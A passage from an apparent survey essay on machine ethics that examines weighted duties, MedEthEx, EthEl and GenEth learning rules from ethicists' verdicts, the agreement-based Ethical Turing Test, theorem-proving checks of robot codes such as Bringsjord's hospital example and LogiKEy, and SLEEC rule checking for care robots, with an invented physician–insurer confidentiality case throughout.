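Maximising total welfare selects correction, while the maximin principle, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, selects confidentiality. Pareto efficiency rules out neither, because it rejects a theory only if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. The procedure makes the disagreement much clearer, but someone still has to choose the criterion and estimate the utilities, and an insurer that did both could get whichever ranking it wanted.

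### Whether duties fit on one scale

The calculation with weights assumes that a breach of confidence and an uncorrected falsehood differ only in amount, so that leaving a falsehood uncorrected for enough days is as bad as one breach. Many philosophers deny this. Walzer's theory of spheres is one reason to doubt it, since he held that different goods have different standards, and a single scale sets an exchange rate between them.

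The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in the 1980s that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Suppose an experienced physician can't say whether silence or disclosure is better. If the two were equally good, any slight change in favour of one, such as a falsehood costing the insurer ten euros less, should settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. In the invented example, by contrast, the two options are tied when correction has a weight of 12.48, and the agent discloses at 12.49.

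One reply from decision theory is that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected value on a single scale, even if nobody has explicitly assigned values to its options. But one of those conditions is that the agent can compare any two options, which is the point in dispute.

A more practical reply is that the agent has to act. A hospital that refuses to assign weights but allows disclosure in "serious" cases has still set a threshold for disclosure. That is a good reason to make the threshold explicit, but it doesn't show that the threshold measures anything, so the hospital shouldn't present 12.48 as a discovery about ethics.

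Another option is to rank duties strictly and use weights only within a rank. Kasenberg and Scheutz outline such a scheme, with weights for norms that are equally important or that cannot be ranked against each other. Weighing the second kind assumes that they can be compared after all, which Raz denies. In their tests, Kasenberg and Scheutz add up all the weights, so 200 instances of damage to the robot count as much as one injury to a person. A strict ranking would prevent that, but if it put confidentiality above preventing fraud, the smallest breach of confidence would outweigh even the largest fraud.

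The best compromise is probably to give the agent a range for each weight, reflecting the physician's uncertainty, and let it act alone only if the answer is the same throughout. With a 20% daily chance of correction, silence is the better choice if the weight for the duty to correct is anywhere from 5 to 12. A range of 5 to 20 includes the point where the answer changes, so the agent should pass the case to a person.

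### The duty that lost

For Ross, an overridden duty doesn't disappear. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help an accident victim acts rightly but still owes the promisee something, if only an explanation. By this standard all five methods are incomplete. The Delft agent runs one plan and drops the other. A weighted agent adds the penalty for the violation to its total, and incurring it creates no further duty. Cointe and colleagues remark that either choice in a dilemma brings some regret, but that regret has no effect in their model. Jiminy at least keeps the defeated argument on record.

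A programmer can fix this by adding a norm for each duty that may be overridden. If the physician's agent stays silent about the illness, it could be required to ask the applicant within a week to correct the form, and to alert the physician if the applicant refuses. If it tells the insurer, it would have to notify the applicant the same day. The programmer has to write these follow-up duties separately because the choice to stay silent does not itself create a duty to contact the applicant.

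## Learning priorities from clinical cases and testing them against ethicists

People who cannot state a general ranking of duties may still agree about particular cases. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, two computer scientists and a philosopher, therefore designed their program, MedEthEx, to work out the ranking from experts' verdicts. MedEthEx advises on a single medical dilemma, which *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes in detail.

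### Scoring a refusal of treatment

MedEthEx addresses cases in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx scores both options on three prima facie duties from biomedical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, and benefiting the patient.

The scores run from −2 to +2. On harm, −2 means the option will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm. The benefit scores work the same way for the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside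 pressure, such as a lack of money, and of internal constraints, such as pain or irrational fear.

In one of the training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection. Without it he will probably die, but his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The published scales give these scores:

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again | Difference (try again minus accept) |
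|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | +2 | −1 | −3 |
| Avoidance of harm | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| Benefit | −2 | +2 | +4 |

The experts' verdict is to accept the refusal, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body.

The +2 for trying again is generous. It means that another conversation will probably prevent his death, although it is unlikely to change beliefs he has held for years. This makes no difference here, but scoring an attempt as if it would succeed could lead a worker to keep pressing a frightened patient whom nobody will persuade.

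### How the program finds a rule

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which matches the number of combinations of two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of benefit. The researchers gave the program four of these cases with the correct verdicts. Swapping the two options in each of these four cases produced four examples of wrong verdicts.

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the correct examples and none of the wrong ones. It starts with a rule so general that each option counts as better than the other. It then makes the rule stricter until it covers no wrong verdicts, adding an alternative clause whenever a correct verdict would otherwise be excluded.

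Under the rule it found, the worker should try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some preventable harm or forgo a large benefit. In the table, this means a difference of at least −2 for autonomy and either at least +1 for harm or at least +3 for benefit. The man with the infection has −3 for autonomy, so the worker should accept his refusal. If he had refused in a panic, the autonomy difference would be −2, and the worker should try again. Across the 18 cases, the rule recommends trying again in seven and accepting the refusal in 11.

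The rule also gave the correct verdict in the 14 cases the researchers had not used for training, though each case was a combination of scores rather than a patient. The correct verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus. The result therefore shows that a short rule can reproduce one body of opinion on a narrow question.

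Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules partly because fixed weights on the duties cannot represent these verdicts. Two cases are enough to prove it. Let a be the weight of autonomy and h the weight of harm, with no benefit at stake:

1. A refusal that is not fully autonomous would allow mild harm. The differences are −2 on autonomy and +2 on harm. The worker should try again, so 2h > 2a, which means that h is greater than a.
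2. A fully autonomous refusal would allow severe harm. The differences are −3 and +4. The worker should accept it, so 4h < 3a, which means that h is less than three-quarters of a.

The worker accepts a refusal when nothing else is at stake, so the weight of autonomy must be positive, and therefore no weights satisfy both conditions. This result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1 for autonomy, 1.1 for harm and 0.6 for benefit would reproduce all 18 verdicts. The experts treat a fully autonomous refusal as nearly decisive, and a scale that stops at +2 is too narrow to represent that.

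### From advice to a reminder and a robot

MedEthEx only advises a person, who then decides. The same team built EthEl, an elder-care system that acts by itself. It reminds a patient to take medication and decides when a refusal is serious enough to notify an overseer, usually a doctor.

The doctor enters when the patient should take the drug, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the greatest benefit the patient could lose, and how many hours each would take to develop. As the hours pass, EthEl raises the scores for harm and lost benefit, and it reminds the patient or notifies the doctor once the learned rule favours doing so. It therefore notifies the doctor sooner about a missed drug that prevents serious harm than about one that only makes the patient more comfortable.

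EthEl reuses the rule from MedEthEx but replaces "try again" with "notify the overseer". This substitution is doubtful because a notification tells someone else about the refusal, whereas the matter stays between nurse and patient when a nurse raises a treatment again. Under the learned rule, nobody should challenge a fully autonomous refusal, however harmful, but the doctor's entries cover timing, harm and benefit and not the patient's reasons for refusing. Someone therefore has to judge the patient's autonomy, or the designers have to assume an answer.

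*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any dilemma that an ethicist can describe as a choice between two acts. The ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter, scores them and states which act is right. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the software prompts the ethicist for a missing feature or a finer scale.

Suppose an ethicist considers two applicants for life insurance who have each concealed an illness that their consent to disclosure does not cover. She decides that the physician should keep silent about the first applicant but disclose the illness of the second, a bus driver with epilepsy. If both cases have the same scores for confidentiality and truth, GenEth reports a contradiction. She might resolve it by adding danger to other people as a feature. Working from cases has an advantage over asking her for a ranking, because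 she might not have thought of that feature without the second case.

The learned rule can still fail outside its training cases. GenEth used six cases to learn a rule for when a car should take control from its driver. One clause prefers the option that better keeps the car in its lane, and another prefers the option that better prevents imminent harm. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, the first clause favours taking control and steering back, while the second favours leaving the driver alone, so the rule ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything such a system might face. More cases might remove this fault.

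In 2017, the Andersons and Vincent Berenz presented an eldercare robot that uses a learned rule to choose everything it does. At each step it scores the available acts, such as charging its battery, reminding a patient or notifying an overseer, and performs the one the rule ranks highest. Even recharging has an ethical score, because the robot can't remind patients if its battery is flat. A contradiction in the rule is more serious in this robot than in MedEthEx, because no person reviews each choice.

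### Five ethicists and 28 questions

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. The name refers to Turing's test of whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

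The ethicists gave the same answer as the system in 123 of 140 responses, or about 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

There are two reasons to discount the figure. About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, and the researchers give no separate agreement rate for the rest. One of the five ethicists was also the project's own, and he or she agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 responses, or 85%.

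The pattern of disagreement is more informative than the percentage. The ethicists gave 17 dissenting answers on 11 questions, with never more than two on the same question, so two ethicists must have dissented on six questions and one on the other five. The researchers conclude that a majority on all 28 questions shows a consensus, but on six of them the four outside ethicists were evenly split, and the majority depended on the project's own ethicist, who never dissented.

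If each question had two possible answers, as the dilemmas do, no system could have scored higher with these judges. The best strategy is to give the majority's answer every time, which yields exactly 123 matches, so the missing 12% reflects disagreement among the ethicists. On the same assumption, pairs of outside ethicists agreed on average only 77% of the time, less often than they agreed with the system. This doesn't make the system better at ethics than they are, because anyone who always sides with the majority will agree with individual ethicists more often than they agree with each other.

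The researchers expect that rewording the questions to point more clearly to the relevant ethical features would improve the result. It probably would, but it would also do part of the ethicists' work for them, and a nurse has to identify the relevant features of a case without that help.

The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma for which MedEthEx was built. Anderson and Anderson reply that an autonomous system is unlikely to be given such a sensitive decision. Their reply is sensible, but the evidence is still weakest for the most clinical of the four dilemmas.

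### A clinical aid without a stated rule

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, published by Meier and colleagues in 2022, describes a program that advises on a range of dilemmas in medical institutions. It uses the same three duties as MedEthEx but represents a case as a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for a factor and has a numerical value. Weighted links determine how strongly one node affects another, and the program updates the values repeatedly until they settle. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's output comes closer to the recommended answer in known cases.

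A network of this kind can use more detail about a patient than three scores provide, but it does not produce a short rule that a nurse could read and dispute. Although its weights can be inspected, each recommendation depends on all of them together.

Meier and colleagues called their first results promising and the study a proof of concept, and they also asked whether anyone should entrust clinical ethics to a machine. The journal published critical commentaries alongside the paper, including Barwise and Pickering's *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist*. In another, Maya Sabatello objects to building such tools without disability ethics. Her concern also applies to MedEthEx, because its benefit score is a judgement about a patient's quality of life, and a healthy scorer may rate life with a disability lower than the person living it does.

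### The objection to learning from intuitions

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to any use of experts' verdicts as training data. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have shown that morally irrelevant details can change people's intuitions. They add that professional ethicists do no better than other people. The support for this last claim is thin, since they admit in a footnote that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't study their intuitions directly.

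They also object that the scoring makes a person's autonomy more valuable when more people would profit from violating it. If a company could please 10,000 shareholders by testifying falsely against an innocent manager and sending her to prison, they argue, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough.

This objection holds against a system that adds up scores, but MedEthEx doesn't add them. Under its rule, a fully autonomous refusal prevails whatever the benefit. The objection is still partly right, because Anderson and colleagues let the number of people affected influence each duty's score. A designer could therefore include the shareholders in the benefit score, and a rule learned from other cases might let that score prevail.

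Hooker and Kim want to derive the rules from what makes a reason for acting coherent. They describe an act by an action plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Anyone who treats the reasons as sufficient must accept them as sufficient for everyone. An agent a with reasons C and act A therefore has to satisfy this condition:

◇Poss(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

◇ means "a can rationally believe that", Poss means "it is physically possible that", ∀x means "for every agent x", and ⇒ links reasons to the act they are taken to justify. In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. An agent that lies because deceiving someone is convenient fails this test, since nobody would believe such lies if everyone told them.

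The plan must also respect other people's autonomy, which on this account means not interfering with their coherent action plans. If a pedestrian plans to cross the street when no cars are coming, pulling her back from an empty street interferes with her plan, but pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not, because she never planned to cross in front of one. Two plans that can never apply in the same circumstances do not interfere with each other. A third condition requires the agent to choose, from the acts that pass these tests, one it can rationally believe has the greatest expected utility.

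Hooker and Kim apply this to a reminder system like EthEl. A patient refuses a drug that would only make her more comfortable, and the experts say the system should not notify the overseer, out of respect for her autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that she may prefer that the overseer not know, but a preference is not an action plan, and notifying the overseer doesn't stop her from doing anything she planned to do. They found no justification for the experts' verdict in Buchanan and Brock's book beyond the authors' opinion. Since notifying doesn't violate her autonomy on Hooker and Kim's account, the system should notify the overseer because that has the greater expected benefit.

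They then change the example so that the patient loses some privileges after a notification. The notification can now interfere with her plans, unless she gave informed consent to this rule when she entered the institution. If she understood and accepted the rule, she can't coherently plan to skip the drug and still use the privileges. The institution has to make sure she understood the consequences and had realistic alternatives.

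This is a better account of consent than a single number for autonomy, but it gives secrets very little protection. In the life-insurance case, the applicant wants his physician to say nothing about the illness he has concealed, but on this account that wish is only a preference. If he plans to obtain the policy by lying, the plan fails the test of universal adoption, so stopping him would not violate his autonomy either. A duty of confidentiality would need another basis, which might be that if every physician exposed patients' false statements to insurers, patients would stop telling their physicians the truth, and physicians would no longer have the information needed to expose them.

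Hooker and Kim's method needs human judgement for more than matters of fact, though they claim otherwise. They leave the concept of interference unanalysed, and a programmer has to decide what counts as utility. Treating a patient's wish for privacy as outside autonomy is also a moral choice, and many clinicians would reject it. Hooker and Kim do make such choices explicit, whereas with a learned rule they can stay hidden in the training cases.

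### Learning from a judge's reasons

In MedEthEx, an expert supplies scores and a verdict. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes an agent that learns from corrections that include a reason. The agent stores its norms as defaults with priorities, following John Horty's logic. It learns which duties it has from a "moral judge" and learns how to carry them out by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward.

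When the agent breaks a duty, the judge names the duty and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent adds a rule linking the two, if it doesn't already have one, and ranks that rule above the ones it acted on. Suppose the physician's agent told the insurer about the illness to correct a falsehood. A judge could reply "keep silent, because the illness is outside the consent", and the agent would then rank that rule above its rule about correcting falsehoods.

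Dargasz tested the agent in a simulation where it had to deliver a package across a narrow bridge without pushing anyone off, and to rescue people who fell into the water. The judge taught it to put rescue first. The agent delivered the package in all 1,000 test episodes and carried out a rescue in all 631 where someone ended up in the water. It broke the ban on pushing in exactly the 44 episodes where it had detected a conflict between its two duties.

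The agent had therefore learned the intended ranking of duties and acted on it. But the judge was a program with that ranking written in, so the experiment does not show that the agent could learn from clinicians, who are less consistent.

The learned order, like a rank fixed in advance, does not depend on how serious an illness is, unless the judge later teaches the agent to recognise the danger as a separate reason. MedEthEx can at least distinguish mild harm from severe harm.

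### What agreement with experts can show

The idea of comparing a machine's morals with a person's goes back to Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, who proposed a "comparative moral Turing test" in 2000. A judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's conduct and one of a machine's, and picks the less moral one. The machine passes if the judge does not pick it significantly more often than the human. The Andersons preferred trained ethicists as the standard, because ordinary people often behave badly.

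Researchers have since run a version of this test on language models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people compared advice from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes a newspaper column on ethics. Across 50 dilemmas, they rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. The ratings don't show whether Appiah or a hospital's ethics committee would have agreed with that advice, and the dilemmas did not come from a clinic.

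Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) remark in *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* that ways of measuring how closely an agent's behaviour matches a human's remain quite arbitrary. In *A Lesson From AI*, Wright (2022) summarises a more basic criticism by Gonzalo Génova and two colleagues, who argue that ethics is not an imitation game.

Agreement is still useful for rejecting bad rules. If a program had nurses keep pressing every patient who refuses treatment on religious grounds, a panel of ethicists would expose the fault within a few questions. But high agreement is much weaker evidence for a rule than low agreement is against it. Anderson and colleagues note that medicine has only recently moved away from a paternalistic model in which the patient had little say. A program trained on the earlier consensus could have matched the experts of that time almost perfectly while overriding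 patients' wishes.

Matching answers may also rest on different reasons. One ethicist might want the physician to keep silent because the consent form doesn't cover the illness, and another because the illness is trivial. A program whose answer matches both in this case must differ from one of them when the illness is serious. The Andersons rightly wanted to compare the principles behind the answers too, but their published score counts only matching answers.

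The test also uses cases that someone has already described. MedEthEx relies on its user to judge whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest question at the bedside. An agreement rate on prepared questions can't measure how often a tired nurse would enter +2 where a psychiatrist would enter +1, and that one-point difference reverses the advice whenever refusal would cause harm.

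The agreement rate cannot show who is right when experts disagree. The four outside ethicists split evenly on six questions, and a system that gave the opposite answers to those questions would have matched them just as often. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not decide such questions, and they offer GenEth as a way to find out whether the disputants differ over the relevant features, their degree or their relative weight. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to act anyway, and that not choosing is itself a choice. For example, if the physician's agent refers the concealed illness to a person and sends nothing while it waits, it keeps the applicant's secret during that time, and the insurer may issue the policy before the person decides.

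## Checking a set of rules for contradictions and gaps

A program that agrees with ethicists on prepared questions may still get the next case wrong. A proof about the rules covers every situation the formulas can describe, and it can be completed before anyone builds an agent. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, therefore trust proofs more than tests. They propose that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible under a code people have chosen. If it can't determine whether an action is permissible, it should stop and consult those people.

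### One test for three properties

Suppose N is a set of rules, G is an outcome that people want, and r is one of the rules. Before putting the rules into an agent, a designer would like to know that they don't contradict each other, that G follows from them, and that r is not redundant. A prover can examine all three by looking for a model, which is a situation in which every formula in a given set is true:

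- N is consistent if it has a model.
- N guarantees G if N and ¬G together have no model.
- r is redundant if the other rules and ¬r together have no model.

The consistency test has to come first, because a contradictory set of rules has no model. Adding ¬G still leaves it without one, so the set appears to guarantee any outcome G.

### Two robots and four codes

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues set their example in an imagined hospital in 2020. One robot tends a patient on life support, who should gradually come off it as her strength returns. The robot could end the life support without authorisation, which would supply organs to five people on waiting lists. Another robot controls the medication of a patient in extreme pain and could delay the drug, which is very costly, to save the hospital money.

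The best of the four possible outcomes, in the authors' ranking, is that life support continues and the drug arrives on time. A late drug alone is bad, ending life support alone is worse, and doing both is worst. They compare four candidate codes:

| Code | Duty of the life-support robot | Duty of the medication robot | Outcomes possible if both robots obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None stated | Second worst or worst |
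| J* | End life support | Delay the drug | Worst |
| O | None stated | Do not delay the drug | Best or second worst |
| O* | Do not end life support | Do not delay the drug | Best |

All four codes are consistent, including J*, which leads to the worst outcome. Only O* guarantees the best one, and the proof is short:

1. O* is in force, and O* includes O.
2. By O, the medication robot ought not to delay the drug.
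3. By O*, the life-support robot ought not to end life support.
4. Both robots do what they ought to do.
5. Life support continues and the drug arrives on time, which is the best outcome.

For O, a prover finds a counter-model instead. In it, the medication robot gives the drug on time and the life-support robot ends life support. Neither has broken a duty, because O contains no duty for the life-support robot. So O allows the best outcome but does not guarantee it.

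In step 4, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot is also obliged to see to it that it has that obligation. The codes state only ordinary obligations, so Bringsjord and colleagues leave it to human overseers to establish, with an interactive prover, that these are stringent. The proof therefore shows what happens if the robots obey. Showing that a particular program does obey would require examining its code.

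The authors want overseers to be able to follow the reasoning, so they recommend a style of proof whose steps resemble ordinary argument. A mismatch between the English and the formulas remains a risk, and their own paper contains one. In the English version of J*, the life-support robot has the duty to delay the drug, but in the formula the medication robot has it. A prover uses only the formula, so an overseer who had read only the English would have approved a different code from the one the prover used.

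The prover showed only that O* leads to the outcome the authors had labelled best, not that O* is the best code. Their ranking gives no visible weight to the five people waiting for organs. If someone instead gave the top label to the outcome in which life support ends and the drug is late, because five people live and the hospital saves money, the same kind of proof would select J*.

Choosing a code by the outcome it guarantees is a consequentialist method, even though Bringsjord and colleagues say they have no preference among ethical theories and label outcomes with symbols instead of numbers to avoid suggesting a utilitarian calculation. A person who thinks ending the patient's life support is wrong whatever the benefits could reject J and J* without ranking any outcomes.

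### The same example in a simpler logic

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, repeated the example with Hyper, a general-purpose theorem prover, and confirmed that only O* guarantees the best outcome. The original used John Horty's logic for several agents, which has an operator for what an agent ought to bring about. Furbach and colleagues replaced this logic with standard deontic logic, citing a claim that the two are not essentially different.

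The replacement turns "the robot ought to see to it that life support continues" into "it ought to be that the robot does not end life support". Bringsjord and colleagues had explicitly rejected that reading. The change causes no problem in the hospital example, because each action belongs to one robot. It could matter in an office, where "it ought to be that the assistant notifies the patient" doesn't specify whether the duty falls on the assistant or on the physician who supervises her.

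The simpler logic also removes the need for a separate assumption that the robots obey. In standard deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is true in every ideal world. Furbach and colleagues make the ranking of outcomes hold in those worlds too, and then ask Hyper whether these formulas have a model:

N ∧ O* ∧ ◇¬(best outcome)

N contains the definitions of the codes and the ranking, and ◇ means "in at least one ideal world". Hyper therefore searches for an ideal world without the best outcome. In any such world, O* rules out both ending life support and delaying the drug, so the best outcome follows, which is a contradiction. With O instead, Hyper can complete a model in which the life-support robot acts. O* makes obedience part of what "ideal" means, so the contradiction shows that the best outcome occurs wherever everyone keeps the rules.

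This version also shows why the consistency check has to come first. If O* and J* were both in force, the life-support robot would have contradictory duties, so there would be no ideal world. Hyper would then find no ideal world that lacks the best outcome, and the contradictory combination would pass the test.

Before searching, the software translates the formulas into description logic, a language for categories and the relations between them, and then into if-then clauses. The short version of the paper, *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015), reports that Hyper took 2.596 seconds in total and another reasoner, Pellet, took 2.548 seconds. The longer version reports that Hyper's search took only 0.048 seconds and the translation took the rest. But the example has fewer than twenty formulas, and Bringsjord and colleagues expected a real robot to need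 up to four million once the code includes facts such as the hospital's floor plan. These times therefore don't show how the software would perform in a hospital.

Furbach and colleagues also examined the three formalisations of Chisholm's puzzle described earlier, replacing the physician who ought to notify his patient with a thief who ought to be punished. Hyper found one formalisation contradictory, and the same kind of search can show that each of the other two contains a redundant rule.

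The rule that a man who doesn't steal ought not to be punished is redundant here only because the set includes the fact that this man did steal. Deleting it would be a mistake, because it is still needed for men who don't steal. A designer therefore has to find out why a rule is redundant before removing it.

### Changing the logic and keeping the rules

A contradiction may come from the rules or from the logic in which someone has stated them. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, present LogiKEy, a framework that lets a user test one against the other. It has three layers:

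- the logic, which defines operators such as "it is obligatory that"
- a theory stated in that logic, such as part of a data protection law
- particular cases to which the user applies the theory

Most provers have one logic built in. LogiKEy instead defines each logic inside classical higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as things. The obligation operator of standard deontic logic becomes a short definition:

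Oφ := λw. ∀v (Rwv → φv)

This means that φ is obligatory in world w if φ is true in every world v that is ideal relative to w (Rwv). The user can replace the definition with one from another logic and rerun the same rules and cases. LogiKEy uses existing software for the search, mainly the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which calls on automatic provers to look for proofs and on programs such as Nitpick to look for models.

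In the GDPR example described earlier, replacing standard deontic logic with system E removed the contradiction, which suggests that the contradiction came from the logic rather than the law. The other main case study, which is much larger, formalises the philosopher Alan Gewirth's principle of generic consistency.

This flexibility has two drawbacks. First, higher-order logic is undecidable, meaning no procedure can decide every formula, so a user may sometimes get no answer. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that this often doesn't hinder experiments in practice, and that questions from simpler logics remain decidable after the translation. Second, a user who keeps changing the logic until a contradiction disappears may hide a real conflict, as a preference-based logic can hide the physician's conflict.

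### Rules of the form "when, then, unless"

Few nurses or lawyers can write formulas for a prover, so a group of researchers, many of them at York and Toronto, use a small language close to English for what they call SLEEC rules. These rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), they govern how a robot responds to particular conditions and do not set its overall goals.

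Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate the language with ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Three of its rules are:

| When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy, in which case remind her later |
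| The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | No exception |
| The user is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The user does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes |

A rule can have several exceptions, and the last one that applies prevails. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a healthcare robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If she is undressed, it refuses, but if she is also highly distressed, it opens them. The order of the exceptions therefore ranks the robot's duties, with relieving severe distress above protecting privacy.

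Earlier formalisations treated "unless" as "or", which lost this ranking. The statement "the robot opens the curtains, or the user is undressed, or she is highly distressed" is true whenever the user is undressed and highly distressed, whether or not the robot opens the curtains.

### A fall, a refusal and a fire

The rules for smoke and falls each look sensible, but they can conflict. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The robot must call emergency support by minute 3 because of the smoke, but must not call before minute 4 because of the refusal. (The paper's text gives the ban as three minutes, but the rules still conflict if the alarm follows the fall closely enough.)

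Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The smoke rule always allows two minutes for the call, so the robot can wait until the ban ends. This restores consistency, but partly by weakening the user's right to refuse. The shorter ban also applies to falls without a fire, so after one minute no rule forbids the robot from calling for help against her wishes.

An exception for fire would be more precise but is hard to state in this language. Under the semantics in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), the robot checks a rule's conditions only when an event triggers the rule, so an alarm that sounds a minute after the fall would be too late to lift the ban. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority over the refusal in their account of the working robot, but their revised rules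 don't include this priority.

The fall rule also fails when the user is unconscious. She can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when she needs it most. The revised rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive, so the robot must now be able to check, for example by asking whether she is all right and listening for an answer. A consistency test alone would not have found this fault, because it involves no contradiction. Someone first had to write down that the robot must be able to summon help for an unresponsive person.

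### What the checking tools have found

Two tools search for such faults. SLEEC-TK examines pairs of rules, including the order and timing of events. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set into a form of first-order logic and searches for timelines of events that fit it. It tests for five kinds of fault:

- **Vacuous conflict.** Triggering a rule always leads to a breach. For example, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it to open them within 40.
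- **Situational conflict.** The rules clash only in some circumstances, such as a fall followed by a fire.
- **Redundancy.** The other rules already imply a rule.
- **Excessive restriction.** The rules prevent something that the robot should be able to do.
- **Insufficiency.** The robot can keep every rule and still cause a harm that the designers listed.

Insufficiency is easy to overlook. The rule "Open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed" cancels the duty to open the curtains when the user is undressed but doesn't forbid opening them, so a robot that opened them anyway would still have followed the rule.

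A set of rules should be checked as a whole, because checking two rules at a time can miss a contradiction. In an example adapted from Feng and colleagues, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall, must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling, and must not leave her within 30 minutes of the fall. The robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three, because the first two require it to leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

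*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends repairing vacuous conflicts before situational ones and checking for redundancy last. If two rules always conflict over the same event, no permitted timeline contains that event, so any other rule triggered by the event will appear redundant until someone removes the conflict.

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems with 233 rules and reported 62 faults, or about one for every four rules. Four of the systems, with 125 of the rules, were for health or personal care: ALMI, a health monitor, a robot that helps people dress, and a system that guides patients through emergency triage. The dressing robot had 31 rules and 39 exceptions. The people who wrote the rules, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, also co-wrote the paper. The results show that careful people write faulty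 rules, but they don't measure how often a hospital's own staff would do so.

The number of faults is uncertain. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) also report 233 rules for the first version of the tool, but only 40 faults, and don't explain the difference. Their main contribution is a new version with clearer explanations. The original listed the value of every condition the robot could measure at each moment, and the new one omits more than 80% of these values when it explains a situational conflict. In a small trial, a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor all resolved faults faster with the new version. But each person used the two versions on different systems, so easier cases may account for part of the gain.

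More recent work tries to detect conflicts earlier. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) start with human values, state them as goals alongside the system's other goals, and derive SLEEC rules from them. They applied the method to a network of medical body sensors.

A set of rules that passes these tools' checks may still contain contradictions or gaps. Feng and colleagues' method detects situational conflicts only when one rule directly blocks the response another requires. The tests for restriction and insufficiency depend on people listing what the robot must be able to do and what it must never do. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to determine when a set of rules is sufficient.

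### A consistent set of bad rules

The same kind of repair that made the care robot's rules consistent could do serious damage in the insurance case. Here are two invented rules for the physician's agent:

- When the insurer's letter arrives, do not tell the insurer about any illness outside the consent for 30 days.
- When you notice that the applicant has concealed an illness, tell the insurer within 7 days.

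If the physician notices the concealed illness on the day the letter arrives, the rules conflict. A checking tool could produce this timeline and highlight the two clauses. Shortening the ban from 30 days to 5 would make the rules consistent, because the agent could always wait out the ban and still meet the seven-day limit. But the agent would then reveal the patient's secret on the sixth day without breaking a rule.

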